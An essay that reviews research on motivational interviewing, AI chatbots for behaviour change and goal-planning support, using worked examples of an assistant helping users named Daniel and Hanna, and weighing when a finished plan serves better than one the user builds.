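A counsellor using motivational interviewing can still share what they know, including advice the client has asked for or agreed to hear. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) lists unsolicited advice, along with warnings and confrontation, among the things a counsellor should avoid.

Miller and Rollnick recommend asking, offering information, and then asking again. If Daniel mentions that he sleeps badly, the assistant could first ask what he already knows about alcohol and sleep, and whether he would like to hear more. If he would, it could tell him that alcohol helps many people fall asleep but tends to disturb the second half of the night. Then it could ask how this compares with his own nights. By asking first, the assistant avoids telling him what he already knows, and getting his permission makes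 the information less intrusive. The last question lets him decide whether the information applies to him. If he says that he does wake at four after drinking, he has given his own reason to change.

An assistant should give safety information without asking permission. People who drink heavily every day can become physically dependent on alcohol, and stopping suddenly can cause dangerous withdrawal symptoms, including seizures. If Daniel says that he drinks this much and plans to stop tomorrow, the assistant should tell him to see a doctor first.

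### How well does it work?

The most thorough recent review is *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol* (2023) from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. The review covers drugs as well as alcohol. It pooled 93 randomised trials with 22,776 participants, in which counsellors met people face to face, usually for one to four sessions. The table gives the difference in substance use in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour motivational interviewing, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

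| Compared with | Right after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 (n.s.) |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.12 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Assessment and feedback | no data | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.05 (n.s.) | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |

Motivational interviewing clearly beat no treatment at first, but the advantage shrank. At the short-term follow-up, a random person who had received it had about a 56% chance of doing better than a random untreated person.

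The comparison with usual treatment is the most relevant to Daniel, because usual treatment included advising people to stop drinking or taking drugs. If such advice generally made people defend their habits, the people who got usual treatment should have done much worse than those who got motivational interviewing. They did slightly better at first and slightly worse later. Advice from a clinician may therefore do less harm than the theory suggests, but many participants may also have already decided to change, or some counsellors may have used motivational interviewing badly.

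There was also no clear effect on readiness to change, meaning how far a person has moved from not intending to change towards committing to it. The difference from no treatment was 0.05 standard deviations, in five trials with 1,495 people. This is disappointing for a method designed to make people readier to change, but Cochrane has very low confidence in the figure and judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect.

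Other reviews are also inconclusive. In *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use*, a 2025 meta-analysis of research with homeless people, motivational interviewing reduced substance use by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, but that average comes from only three studies, and its 95% interval ran from a reduction of 0.56 to an increase of 0.01.

In *Instant messaging-delivered brief motivational interviewing for noncommunicable disease patients*, Ho, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 728 smokers in Hong Kong who had conditions such as heart disease or diabetes and no intention to quit. Human counsellors, working without AI, gave half of them a short motivational interview, followed by six months of similar counselling through a messaging app. The counsellors let each person start with any unhealthy habit they wanted to change, such as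 a poor diet, hoping that a small first step would lead to a larger one. The control group got one session of health advice and a booklet.

After three months, 30.8% of the people in the counselling group who were still smoking intended to quit, compared with 18.9% in the control group. After a year, breath and saliva tests confirmed that 15 people in the counselling group (4.1%) and 5 in the control group (1.4%) had stopped smoking. These numbers are small, and fewer than half of those who said they had quit came for the tests. More people in the counselling group said they had quit (9.9%, compared with 7.4%), but that difference could have been due to chance. The counselling group also had much more contact with the researchers, which may have helped regardless of the counselling style. So the method can probably persuade a few reluctant people to change, but most will carry on as before.

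### Do people talk themselves into changing?

According to the theory behind motivational interviewing, skilled counselling leads people to use more change talk and less sustain talk, which in turn leads them to change their behaviour. Magill and colleagues tested this theory by pooling 36 studies, with 3,025 participants, in which researchers had coded recorded sessions statement by statement.

The evidence only partly supported the first link. Counsellors who used more of the recommended skills heard more change talk (a correlation of 0.55), but they also heard more sustain talk (0.40). Longer sessions contain more of all three, which explains part of both correlations. Confrontation, warnings and unsolicited advice correlated with more sustain talk (0.16) and had no clear relationship with change talk. This fits the idea that Daniel would answer a plan with objections, although counsellors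 may also become more confrontational with clients who resist. When Magill and colleagues looked at proportions instead, a higher share of recommended behaviour was associated with a higher share of change talk, but the correlation was only 0.11.

The second link also depends on what one counts. The amount of change talk didn't predict later behaviour at all (−0.01), while more sustain talk predicted worse outcomes (0.19). When the share of change talk was higher, people reduced the problem behaviour slightly more (a correlation of 0.16). Multiplying the two links gives a rough idea of how much of the counsellor's influence could pass through what the client says:

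0.11 × 0.16 ≈ 0.02

That is close to nothing. The real influence may be larger, because the counsellors in these trials were all carefully trained and differed little in skill, which makes correlations smaller. But ratings of their empathy didn't predict what clients did later either.

Even the link between sustain talk and worse outcomes may not be causal. Someone who enjoys drinking and has no wish to stop will probably say so and then carry on, whatever the counsellor does. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* also concludes that less sustain talk mattered more than extra change talk in a trial with harmful drinkers in Goa, India. That analysis followed changes over time, which strengthens the case for a causal link, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to talk in a certain way.

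Some kinds of statement may also matter more than others. *Do what you say and say what you are going to do* (Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley, 2019) pooled 13 studies and found that people whose stated reasons mostly favoured change later showed less addictive behaviour. Statements that they couldn't change or didn't want to predicted more of it. A well-known 2003 study found that statements of commitment late in a session predicted success a year later, but the meta-analysis did not clearly support this. If the pattern is real, asking Daniel why he might drink less would be more useful than getting him to promise that he will.

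Experiments are a stronger test because they can vary the counselling directly. Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues (2012), in *Motivational Interviewing*, compared the full method with a version that kept the warm, accepting relationship but left out attempts to elicit change talk. A third group tried to change without therapy. The full method produced more change talk than the reduced version, but by the end of treatment all groups had cut their drinking by about the same amount. An unplanned analysis suggested that the full method worked faster, and that change talk accounted for its advantage over the reduced version in the week after the first session.

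The larger follow-up, *Dismantling Motivational Interviewing* (Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned 139 problem drinkers to similar groups for eight weeks. Again, all the groups drank less, and they didn't differ. With about 46 people in each group, the trial could have missed a difference of up to roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The participants had also sought treatment, so many had presumably already decided to change, and drawing out their reasons may have added little. Still, neither experiment supports the idea that people change their drinking permanently because a counsellor got them to argue for change.

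### Chatbots that use the method

Language models can imitate motivational interviewing well, at least by the standards used to grade human counsellors. Ali and colleagues built a chatbot that talked with 106 smokers, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit. An automated system, which the team had checked against human raters, classed 98% of the chatbot's statements as consistent with the method, compared with 92% for a collection of good demonstrations by human counsellors. The smokers rated the chatbot's empathy at 42 out of 50, below the average of 46 that nurses received in an earlier study.

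These ratings describe the conversation, and the changes in the smokers themselves were less impressive. On a scale from 0 to 10, their confidence that they could quit rose from 2.8 before the conversation to 4.5 a week later. Their readiness to quit right away rose from 5.2 to 5.5, which could have been chance. The study had no control group, and Ali and colleagues selected people largely because their confidence was low. People chosen for a low score tend to score higher the next time even without help, so some of the rise in confidence may have nothing to do with the chatbot.

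*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) included control groups in a study of 915 US adults aged 45 to 75 who had never had bowel cancer screening. One group talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot instructed to use motivational interviewing. The others read a single message that GPT-4.1 had written for someone of their age and gender, a leaflet by medical experts, or an unrelated story. Compared with the story, the chatbot and the single AI message raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 or 14 points out of 100, and the leaflet raised it by 7.5. The chatbot had no detectable advantage over the single message, although people spent three minutes longer with it. For colonoscopy, neither the chatbot nor the AI message did better than the leaflet.

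This may reflect the chatbot more than the method. On average it wrote 1,226 words to each participant and got 88 in return. With 93% of the words, it was not drawing out people's own reasons. About two thirds of its messages taught facts, and only 1% asked people to consider another perspective. The smoking chatbot seems to have followed the method much more closely, perhaps because clinicians had revised its prompt repeatedly, though the two teams graded the conversations differently.

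Sehgal and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation, and they don't know whether anyone went for screening. Any effect on behaviour would probably be smaller than the effect on intentions. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025), which describes a language model that adapts to how ready people are to improve their diet, also focuses on intentions.

*New Doc on the Block*, a 2025 review of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing, found 15 studies, only three of them randomised trials. Two of those trials compared the method with a chatbot that confronted people, which is a weak comparison. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether language models are as good as standard care for any given behaviour. But conversations with a chatbot can affect behaviour. Sehgal and colleagues mention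 a school programme in which a chatbot talked to parents over two weeks. Three times as many of their children got an HPV vaccination or an appointment for one as in families that received nothing.

### When to start planning

Magill and colleagues suggest that a counsellor can turn to goals once a person's reasons for change outweigh the reasons against. Ali and colleagues told their chatbot to wait until sustain talk had decreased. An assistant can look for the same signs. If Daniel stops defending his evening beers and asks how other people manage without them, he is probably ready to discuss goals. The assistant could then sum up the reasons he has given and ask what, if anything, he would like to do next.

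People often move back and forth between being ready to change and not, according to *Realist-informed review of motivational interviewing for adolescent health behaviors*, so the user may change his mind again. If he answers the first suggestion with a list of objections, the assistant should go back to asking what he wants instead of offering a better suggestion.

The evidence doesn't justify putting people through a long interview before helping them. One or two questions take Daniel little time and may spare him a plan he would only argue with. If he asks for the plan anyway, the assistant should give it to him, because trials haven't shown that direct advice does worse. If he decides to go on drinking as he does now, the assistant can tell him he is welcome to come back to the subject and say no more about it.

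## How can an assistant improve a plan without taking it over?

Hanna has already decided to run, so she needs a better plan than "Monday, Tuesday and Thursday evenings" rather than the kind of conversation that suits Daniel. An assistant can improve her plan a lot by letting her write first and then asking about what is missing. In the main experiment on this approach, people made much better plans but were somewhat less inclined to carry them out. A few well-chosen questions are therefore probably safer than a thorough review.

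### Guidance, suggestions and feedback

Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues randomly assigned 543 UK adults to one of five chatbots, which they used on their phones to set a personal goal and write an if-then plan for it. The control chatbot sent two fixed messages explaining what makes a good goal and a good if-then plan, and people then typed in their own. The second chatbot also guided people through a fixed series of steps. The third gave guidance and suggestions, the fourth gave guidance and feedback, and the fifth gave all three.

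| Average | Control | Guidance | Guidance and suggestions | Guidance and feedback | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the goal (0–4) | 2.15 | 2.74 | 2.63 | 3.41 | 3.62 |
| Quality of the if-then plan (0–4) | 0.85 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 3.29 | 3.24 |
| Perceived difficulty of the goal (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Commitment to the goal (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.06 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
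| Intention to act (apparently 1–7) | 5.87 | 5.56 | 5.52 | 5.36 | 5.22 |

Guidance alone more than doubled the quality of people's plans. The guidance chatbot sent only scripted messages, so it didn't need a language model. Feedback improved the plans much further.

Adding suggestions to guidance didn't improve people's plans, which were slightly worse with suggestions than without them. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues tested only whether suggestions helped, so their analysis couldn't detect harm. A two-sided test of the published statistic gives a *p*-value of about 0.02, which is weak evidence of harm given how many comparisons they made. When people also got feedback, suggestions made their goals a little more specific but didn't improve their plans. The researchers conclude that suggestions are most useful for helping people respond to feedback.

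The control group's low average quality score partly reflects people not using the if-then format they had just read about. Coders gave a plan one point each for using that format, an action that suited the goal, a clear time, and a place. A plan without the format got zero whatever else it contained, so "I will run tomorrow at 6pm" earned no points.

The feedback chatbot kept asking for much the same elements that the coders looked for, so its high scores show that it got people to meet the coders' standard. They don't show that people are more likely to carry out plans that meet it. For example, "If it is six o'clock on Wednesday, then I will run in the park" would get full marks, even though Hanna is usually still at work then.

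### Why were people less inclined to act?

People's intention to act was strongest after using the control chatbot and weakest after using the one with all three features, a difference of about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.53, calculated from the published averages). Commitment followed a similar pattern, but the paper reports the drop between these two groups as 0.10 points (not significant) in the main text and 0.24 points (significant) in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because the published averages differ by 0.26 points.

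People may have become less committed because they saw more clearly how much effort their goals would take. Someone who types "run a marathon" may feel keen until a chatbot asks which mornings they will train. Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues point out that a drop in commitment could then be useful, because it might stop people from holding on to goals that don't suit them.

However, people who had just realised how much work lay ahead should have rated their goals as harder or less attainable. Those who used the full chatbot rated their goals as slightly easier than the control group did, and the two groups' attainability ratings didn't differ. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the guided steps included adjusting the goal's difficulty. Some people may have been put off by their first idea and switched to an easier one.

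The other main explanation is a loss of autonomy, as people may have felt that the chatbot was taking over. If they felt this because the AI supplied ideas, the suggestions chatbot should have weakened intentions more than the feedback chatbot, which gave no examples. Intentions were slightly lower with feedback (5.36, compared with 5.52), though such a small difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps people mind repeated correction more than suggestions. The experiment didn't measure autonomy or ownership, so it can't show whether this explanation is right.

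The wording of the question may also have affected the ratings. People rated their agreement with "I intend to", followed by the action they had planned. It is easier to agree fully with "I intend to exercise more" than with "I intend to run in the park on Monday at six". The chatbots that made people's plans more precise may therefore have lowered this rating without making anyone less motivated.

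Nobody tracked what these people went on to do, and the effects of better plans and weaker intentions could roughly cancel out. On average, if-then plans and stronger intentions both have fairly modest effects on behaviour. An assistant that improves Hanna's plan while making her less keen on it might leave her running about as often as before.

### Feeling accountable to an AI

In the follow-up to Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné's trial of an AI career coach, people who had talked to the coach did better than those who had no support, but hardly differed from those who had filled in a written questionnaire (*d* = 0.08). The coach mainly differed from the questionnaire in making people feel accountable. Right after setting their goals, people who had talked to the coach agreed more with statements such as "I would be held accountable for achieving my goal" than the questionnaire group did (*d* =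 0.43) and than the group without support did (*d* = 0.68).

People who felt more accountable also reported more progress. The researchers estimate that the coach, by making people feel more accountable, raised progress 0.15 points on a seven-point scale compared with the questionnaire (95% interval 0.04 to 0.31). But the total difference in progress between these two groups was 0.11 points and could have been due to chance, so there may have been no benefit to explain. Conscientious people may also feel more accountable and make more progress whatever kind of help they get.

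The comparison with the questionnaire may understate the coach's advantage. The questionnaire took at least 20 minutes, and 53 people assigned to it quit before finishing, so those who stayed were probably more motivated than average. The comparison with no support may overstate the effect of the coaching itself. Of the 105 people analysed in the group without support, 24 had no written goals on record, while everyone in the coach's group had some. Part of the coach's benefit may come from making sure that people wrote their goals down.

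The feeling of accountability also dropped by 0.63 points in the coach's group after two weeks, and the group no longer differed reliably from the questionnaire group. Accountability is therefore a weak basis for an eight-week running plan. It also may not be an entirely healthy motive, since running to avoid disappointing an assistant is close to running because of guilt. At the follow-up, people who felt more accountable rated their goals as slightly less self-concordant (a correlation of −0.15).

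Actual check-ins are more promising than relying on how one conversation left someone feeling. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné cite a 2016 meta-analysis of 138 experiments by Harkin and colleagues, which found that getting people to monitor their progress helped them reach their goals (*d* = 0.40). The effect was larger when people also made a commitment to others or reported their progress publicly. In their comments after two weeks, some participants in the coaching trial asked for reminders or check-ins: 33% of the people without support, 29% of the questionnaire group and 19% of the coach's group.

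### Who should write first?

Research on writing suggests that people feel more ownership of their work when they make the first attempt, mainly because they then make more of the decisions. Gero, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Planning to Revision*, had 253 people write short essays and varied the stage at which an AI helped. Any AI help lowered ownership, but help with planning lowered it only slightly, while having the AI write the draft lowered it most. People felt less ownership the more text and ideas the AI contributed, although these contributions also improved the essays.

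Writing their own outline did little to keep the AI's ideas out of people's drafts. When the AI wrote a draft from a person's own outline, it introduced significantly more of its own ideas than when it only helped with planning. Similarly, if Hanna outlines "three runs a week after work" and asks the assistant to fill in the rest, the assistant will choose the days, the times and the route.

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment by Lee, Yin and colleagues in which about 270 professionals completed a writing task alone, developed their own ideas with an AI, or copied the AI's answer. Copying lowered people's sense of ownership by nearly 20% compared with writing alone, while working with the AI made no meaningful difference. People who copied also became less confident that they could do such a task themselves,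 and they were still less confident after writing a second text without AI. A similar loss of confidence could be a problem for Hanna in week three, when a business trip forces her to change her plan.

Neither experiment varied only the order of work. The people in *PeerPen* who said they preferred to write first were describing their impressions of a single tool. Students interviewed for *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* said they kept a sense of ownership when they set the goals, judged what the AI produced, revised it in their own voice and could explain the result. People can do all of that after an AI has written the first draft, but it takes more discipline than accepting the draft unchanged.

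Starting without the assistant can also improve the user's work, if there is enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents about a civic problem and write an essay defending a decision. Some could use a chatbot from the start, while others could use it only in the last third of the time or not at all. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own wrote better essays and remembered the documents better. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays.

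An essay about a civic problem takes more reading than a running plan, so the time limits don't carry over directly. But the result is a reason to ask for Hanna's own attempt when she has time at her kitchen table on Sunday, and to insist less when she is in the lift on her way out.

### A procedure in six steps

These findings and those on if-then plans suggest a procedure. The experiments tested parts of it in other settings, so its overall effect on follow-through is unknown.

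| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| Ask for the user's own attempt, however rough | The user makes the first decisions and mentions facts the assistant doesn't know |
| Check the attempt against a short list | Feedback improved plans when the chatbot had clear criteria |
| Point out one gap | Many corrections may weaken the intention to act, and leave little of the user's plan |
| Offer options only if the user is stuck | Suggestions did little by themselves but may help people respond to feedback |
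| Let the user word the result | The wording shows what the user has understood and agreed to |
| Agree on a check-in | Monitoring progress helps, and the feeling of accountability fades |

The list for the second step can start with the coders' four criteria (an if-then format, a suitable action, a time and a place). These mostly concern how complete a plan looks, so the list also needs to cover whether the cue will occur in the person's life, whether the plan is safe for them, and what they will do if something gets in the way.

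A plan usually has several gaps, and the assistant has to choose one to raise. It makes sense to start with anything that could hurt the user, then turn to a cue that is unlikely to occur, and leave wording until last. If the assistant listed every gap in Hanna's draft, she would probably ask it to rewrite the plan, even if it was right about all of them.

In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), 401 people wrote about things they were grateful for, with one of two kinds of AI help. One showed a question to reflect on when the writer had stopped typing for 20 seconds, and the other waited about one second before suggesting words to continue the text. People who got questions gave themselves a larger share when dividing ownership of the text between themselves and the AI than people who got suggested words did. But they didn't rate their own ownership higher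 on a separate scale, they found the system less usable, and some overlooked the questions.

The two versions differed in what they offered as well as when, so the experiment can't show that waiting is better. It does show that help can be so discreet that people miss it. In a chat, the assistant can tell users at the start that they can ask for ideas, and treat "I don't know" as a request for some, so it doesn't have to guess from pauses when to help.

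### Hanna's plan, step by step

Hanna writes that she wants to run three times a week after work and asks for help with a plan. The assistant replies, "Which days do you have in mind, and where would you run? A rough answer is fine, and I can suggest something if you get stuck." Hanna answers, "Monday, Tuesday and Thursday evenings, in the park."

Her draft includes a place and an action, but it lacks a clear starting time and a fallback for bad days, and it schedules runs on two consecutive days. The assistant raises only the consecutive runs, because they could lead to an injury: "Beginners usually do better with a day's rest between runs. Could you move your Monday or Tuesday run?" It tells her a fact she may not know and leaves the solution to her.

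"Not to Wednesday, I usually have to stay late," Hanna writes. "I don't know." She mentions her late Wednesdays, the one thing that would have spoiled a finished plan, only because she had to move a run herself. She has also said that she is stuck, so the assistant offers some options: "You could run on a weekend morning, or start with two runs a week and add a third later. Or is there another time you'd enjoy more?" Hanna remembers that her friend Aylin runs on Saturday mornings and decides to join her, which the assistant couldn't have suggested because it didn't know about Aylin.

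"Evening" could mean any time before bed, so the assistant also asks, "What will be your signal to go on Monday and Thursday?" Hanna writes, "Shutting down my computer, I suppose."

The assistant then asks her to put the whole plan in her own words. It also suggests that in the first week she run for one minute for every two minutes of walking, a ratio she can't be expected to work out for herself. This advice doesn't depend on her calendar or her friends, so she loses little by getting it ready-made.

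Hanna writes, "When I shut down my computer on Monday and Thursday, I get changed and go to the park. Saturday mornings I run with Aylin. One minute running, two walking." The assistant leaves "Saturday mornings" as it is, even though it isn't a precise time, because the two friends will have to agree on one anyway.

Finally, the assistant asks Hanna when she wants to review how the week went, and she chooses Sunday evening. If the assistant can send messages on its own, it writes to her then. If it can't, it should say so and offer to put a note in her calendar, because promising a check-in that never comes is worse than not promising one.

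On Sunday, the assistant first asks what happened. Suppose Hanna ran on Monday and Saturday but went straight home on Thursday because it was raining. She now has a real obstacle to plan for, and she can choose a response better than she could a week earlier. The check-in is also a reason to leave some gaps in the plan alone at first, since many will either turn out not to matter or become obvious to Hanna within a week.

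### How the procedure can go wrong

The easiest mistake is to ask too many questions. The assistant could also have asked Hanna about her shoes, her route, the weather, her past attempts and what running means to her. Each question is sensible, but together they would turn a simple request into an interview. Conversations with the AI career coach averaged 49 messages for three goals. People who exchanged more messages had more specific goals but didn't make more progress (a correlation of 0.01). This is weak evidence that longer conversations don't help, since people who find it harder to settle on goals may also talk for longer. Still, the assistant should ask a question only if the answer could change the plan.

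Leading questions are harder to spot. "Wouldn't it be easier to run before work?" is a suggestion phrased as a question. Hanna may agree because she doesn't want to argue, and then write the morning runs into her plan in her own words. Anyone reading the conversation would think she had built the plan herself. If the assistant thinks mornings would be better, it should say so and explain that meetings rarely get in the way at seven o'clock. She can then reply that she has never managed to get up before seven.

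An AI coach can influence which goals people choose, even when it is told to follow their priorities. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné asked everyone in their trial to set career goals, but 40% of the goals set with such a coach had nothing to do with careers, compared with 13% in the group without support and 11% in the questionnaire group. Fitness and health made up 15% of the goals in the coach's group and about 1% in each of the other groups. The researchers think the coach brought out what people really cared about, and people in its group with at least one such goal rated their goals as more self-concordant. But a coach that kept bringing up exercise could produce the same numbers, and people might not notice the difference.

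An assistant can also go too far in avoiding suggestions. If it asks Hanna "What do you notice about Monday and Tuesday?", she has to guess what it already knows. Working out the answer is unlikely to make her more attached to the plan, and it may feel like a test. An assistant that knows a relevant fact should state it.

A false choice gives the user a decision that hardly matters. If the assistant asks Hanna, "Would you rather run at six or half past six on Wednesday?", it has already picked the day and left her only the time. Offering her three schedules, two of them plainly unsuitable, is a less obvious false choice. In the postcard experiment, even a real choice between finished texts didn't make people feel more in control. If Hanna answers "neither", the assistant should ask what would suit her better instead of offering two more times.

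## When is a finished plan the better help?

Building a plan step by step suits Hanna because she has a free Sunday evening and has to do the running herself for two months. Many requests don't meet these conditions, and for those a finished plan is often better. Even if Hanna asks for a finished plan, an assistant has little reason to refuse. It can usually keep much of the benefit of a user-built plan by asking her one question or leaving a few choices open.

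### Situations that favour a finished plan

A finished plan is most clearly the better help when the problem is urgent. Someone whose kitchen pipe has burst needs to be told at once to turn off the water at the main valve, keep away from wet sockets and call a plumber. They are already motivated enough, and any questions can wait until the water is off. Milder time pressure has a similar effect. In the essay experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee, people with only ten minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start.

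A finished plan can be the better help when the user lacks specialist knowledge. A translator who has just become self-employed may not know which forms a first tax return requires, or that a tax number can take weeks to arrive by post. The assistant can't get this information by asking her questions. She will also find it harder to spot mistakes in the plan, so the assistant should state which country and tax year it has assumed and tell her where to check the deadlines.

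A finished plan is also safer when a mistake would be hard to undo. Someone who wants to sell an old laptop should copy the files, check that a few of the copies open, sign out of their accounts, and only then erase the disk. People can often learn from a bad plan by trying it for a week, but someone who erases the disk before copying the files loses them.

People with little time or energy may never get round to making a plan. The father of a newborn who asks for five easy dinners and a shopping list might enjoy the meals slightly more if he chose them himself. But he has slept for four hours, and without the list he probably won't cook.

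One-off actions need less lasting motivation than a plan like Hanna's, which has to keep working through bad weather and busy weeks. To renew a passport, a person has to get a photo taken, fill in a form and send it off. They may not care who wrote those steps, and a reminder can keep them from forgetting.

The last case is a task that the assistant carries out itself. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a public statement of the company's aims, lists booking a doctor's appointment, summarising an inbox and planning a birthday party as examples. The user has to check the appointment date but doesn't need to feel attached to the booking. The party fits only partly, because the assistant can order the cake but the user still has to host.

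These conditions can conflict. Someone newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes lacks specialist knowledge and could be harmed by mistakes, but they also have to cook, eat and exercise differently for years. The sensible solution is to divide the plan, so that they get the medical parts ready-made from their doctor or a source their doctor trusts, and decide for themselves which breakfasts they are willing to eat and when they will walk.

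### How much better does the finished plan have to be?

In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, people acted on 65% of the goals they had written themselves (1.95 out of three) and 47.7% of those an AI had written (1.43 out of three). If a plan's value is the chance that the person acts on it times the benefit if they do, acting on a finished plan has to bring 0.65 ÷ 0.477 ≈ 1.36 times the benefit for the two plans to be equally valuable. If a week of running on Hanna's own schedule gives her 10 points of benefit, a week on the assistant's schedule would have to give her at least 13.6.

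The experiment doesn't show whether AI-written goals are that much better, because its quality ratings don't measure benefit.

The factor of 1.36 is uncertain. With 332 people at the follow-up, a rough 95% interval is about 1.2 to 1.55, calculated from the published averages and effect size. The true gap may be smaller for plans than for goals, because Hanna chose her own aim, asked for help, and can change whatever she doesn't like. None of this was true of the people who received AI-written goals. The gap could also be larger, since two weeks is a short time and one small step counted as acting on a goal.

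The table shows how the answer changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of acting, user-built | Chance of acting, finished | How many times better the finished plan must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is as measured | 65% | 48% | 1.36 |
| The true gap is half as large | 65% | 56% | 1.15 |
| The true gap is a quarter as large | 65% | 61% | 1.07 |
| There is no gap | 65% | 65% | 1.00 |
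| The gap is as measured, but one in five people give up while building a plan | 52% | 48% | 1.09 |

If the gap is only a quarter as large as measured, a finished plan needs to be only slightly better than the user's own to be the better help. An assistant that knows a lot about training could probably write such a plan for a beginner, as long as it also knows which evenings she is free.

The last row is easy to overlook. Participants in the experiment had a reason to finish writing their goals, but a user can close the app after the second question. If people who give up do nothing, the advantage of user-built plans would disappear once more than about 27% of users gave up, even if both kinds of plan were equally good. This is why tiredness and lack of time so strongly favour a finished plan.

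### When the user's own plan is unsafe

The calculation changes more sharply if the user's plan could hurt them. Suppose a safe running plan is worth 100 points to Hanna if she acts on it. An injury would cost her 300 points and wipe out the benefit. If her own plan carries an injury risk *r*, its average benefit when she acts on it is

100 × (1 − *r*) − 300 × *r* = 100 − 400*r*.

With the measured chances of acting, a completely safe finished plan is worth 0.477 × 100, or about 48 points. Hanna's own plan is worth 0.65 × (100 − 400*r*). The two are equal when the risk, *r*, is about 6.7%. If the risk is 10%, her own plan is worth 39 points, so the finished plan is better even though she is less likely to act on it.

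Above a risk of 25%, her own plan does more harm than good on average. A user-built plan usually helps because the user follows it more faithfully, but here following it more faithfully increases the harm. Although the numbers are invented, the same would happen with any plan whose dangers outweigh its benefits.

The assistant can also correct Hanna's plan instead of leaving it alone or replacing it. If it points out that running on consecutive days is risky for a beginner and she moves one run, she removes much of the danger and still has a plan she is likely to follow. If no risk remained, that plan would be worth 65 points, more than either alternative. A danger in someone's plan is therefore usually a reason to correct it. Replacing the whole plan makes more sense when it has many serious flaws that the user can't judge. Someone planning their first winter climb may have chosen the wrong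 route, start time and equipment, and correcting these one by one would be slower and riskier than starting from a sound plan.

### Beginners and experienced people

Research on teaching provides another argument for finished plans. A worked example is a problem shown with its complete step-by-step solution. In experiments published in 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper had students learn algebra either by solving problems or by studying worked examples and then solving similar problems. Those who studied examples needed less time and later made fewer mistakes on problems of the same kind, but had no such advantage on other kinds.

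Sweller's explanation is that beginners solve problems largely by searching for a step that brings them closer to the answer. This search takes up most of their working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, and leaves little for noticing how the solution works. Similarly, if Hanna had to invent an eight-week running programme, she might spend an hour adjusting the minutes of running and walking and still not learn how quickly a beginner should progress.

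The benefit of worked examples can turn into a disadvantage as people learn, which researchers call the expertise-reversal effect. In experiments published in 2001, Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues found that trade apprentices learned more from worked examples at first, but later learned more by solving problems themselves. A person who already has a method has to compare every step of someone else's solution with it, which takes effort and adds little. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues found that beginners learned more with a lot of assistance, by about 0.5 standard deviations, while people with more knowledge learned more with little assistance, by about 0.4.

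If Hanna's friend Aylin had run for ten years, she would know how her knees react to hills and how much rest she needs after a long run. A finished schedule would ignore most of this, so she would probably do better to write her own and ask the assistant what she has missed.

But these experiments tested whether people could solve problems, not whether they kept doing something difficult for weeks. Students also study a worked example to learn from it, while someone with a running schedule can just follow it. A finished plan teaches little about planning unless the user thinks about why it was designed that way. The research therefore supports finished plans mainly for beginners who want to learn, and only if the assistant explains its choices.

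It also seems to conflict with Chi and colleagues' finding that people with low self-efficacy lost the most sense of ownership when an AI wrote their goals. Beginners often doubt themselves, so the same person might learn most from a finished plan and feel least attached to it.

Separating knowledge from confidence resolves part of the conflict. Chi and colleagues measured people's general belief in their abilities, not how much they knew about a subject. A surgeon who has never run may be a very confident beginner, and can probably take a complete programme without feeling less capable. Someone who has run for years but doubts every decision knows enough to write a plan, and an assistant that wrote it for them would deprive them of a chance to see that. A beginner with little confidence is the difficult case. They need the technical parts ready-made, but they can still make a few decisions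 they are certain to get right, such as where to run. The self-efficacy result is too weak to justify withholding information that a nervous beginner needs.

Teachers usually show a worked example of one problem and then ask the student to solve another. An assistant could likewise show Hanna what a good plan looks like by writing a complete one for an invented beginner, with a reason for each choice, and then ask her to write her own. This may work less well than it does in algebra, because the examples from Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues' chatbots did little to improve people's plans.

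Teachers leave out more steps of the solution as students improve, which researchers call fading. For a user who keeps coming back, the assistant could write the whole schedule in the first month, let the user fill in the days in the second, and only comment on the user's draft in the third.

### Should an adult who asks for a plan simply get one?

Someone might object that Hanna, not the assistant, should decide which kind of help she gets, even if another kind would work better. She is an adult, her running is her own business, and if she asks for a plan, she should get one. An assistant that asks her questions instead, because it thinks she will benefit from answering them, is being paternalistic, meaning that it overrides her wishes for her own good.

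This objection has a lot of merit. People delegate all the time to trainers, accountants and cookbooks without losing control of their lives. In self-determination theory, someone who willingly lets an assistant plan their week is still acting autonomously. The evidence on follow-through also describes averages, and many people did act on the goals an AI had written for them. Hanna may know that she is good at following schedules, but the assistant usually can't tell.

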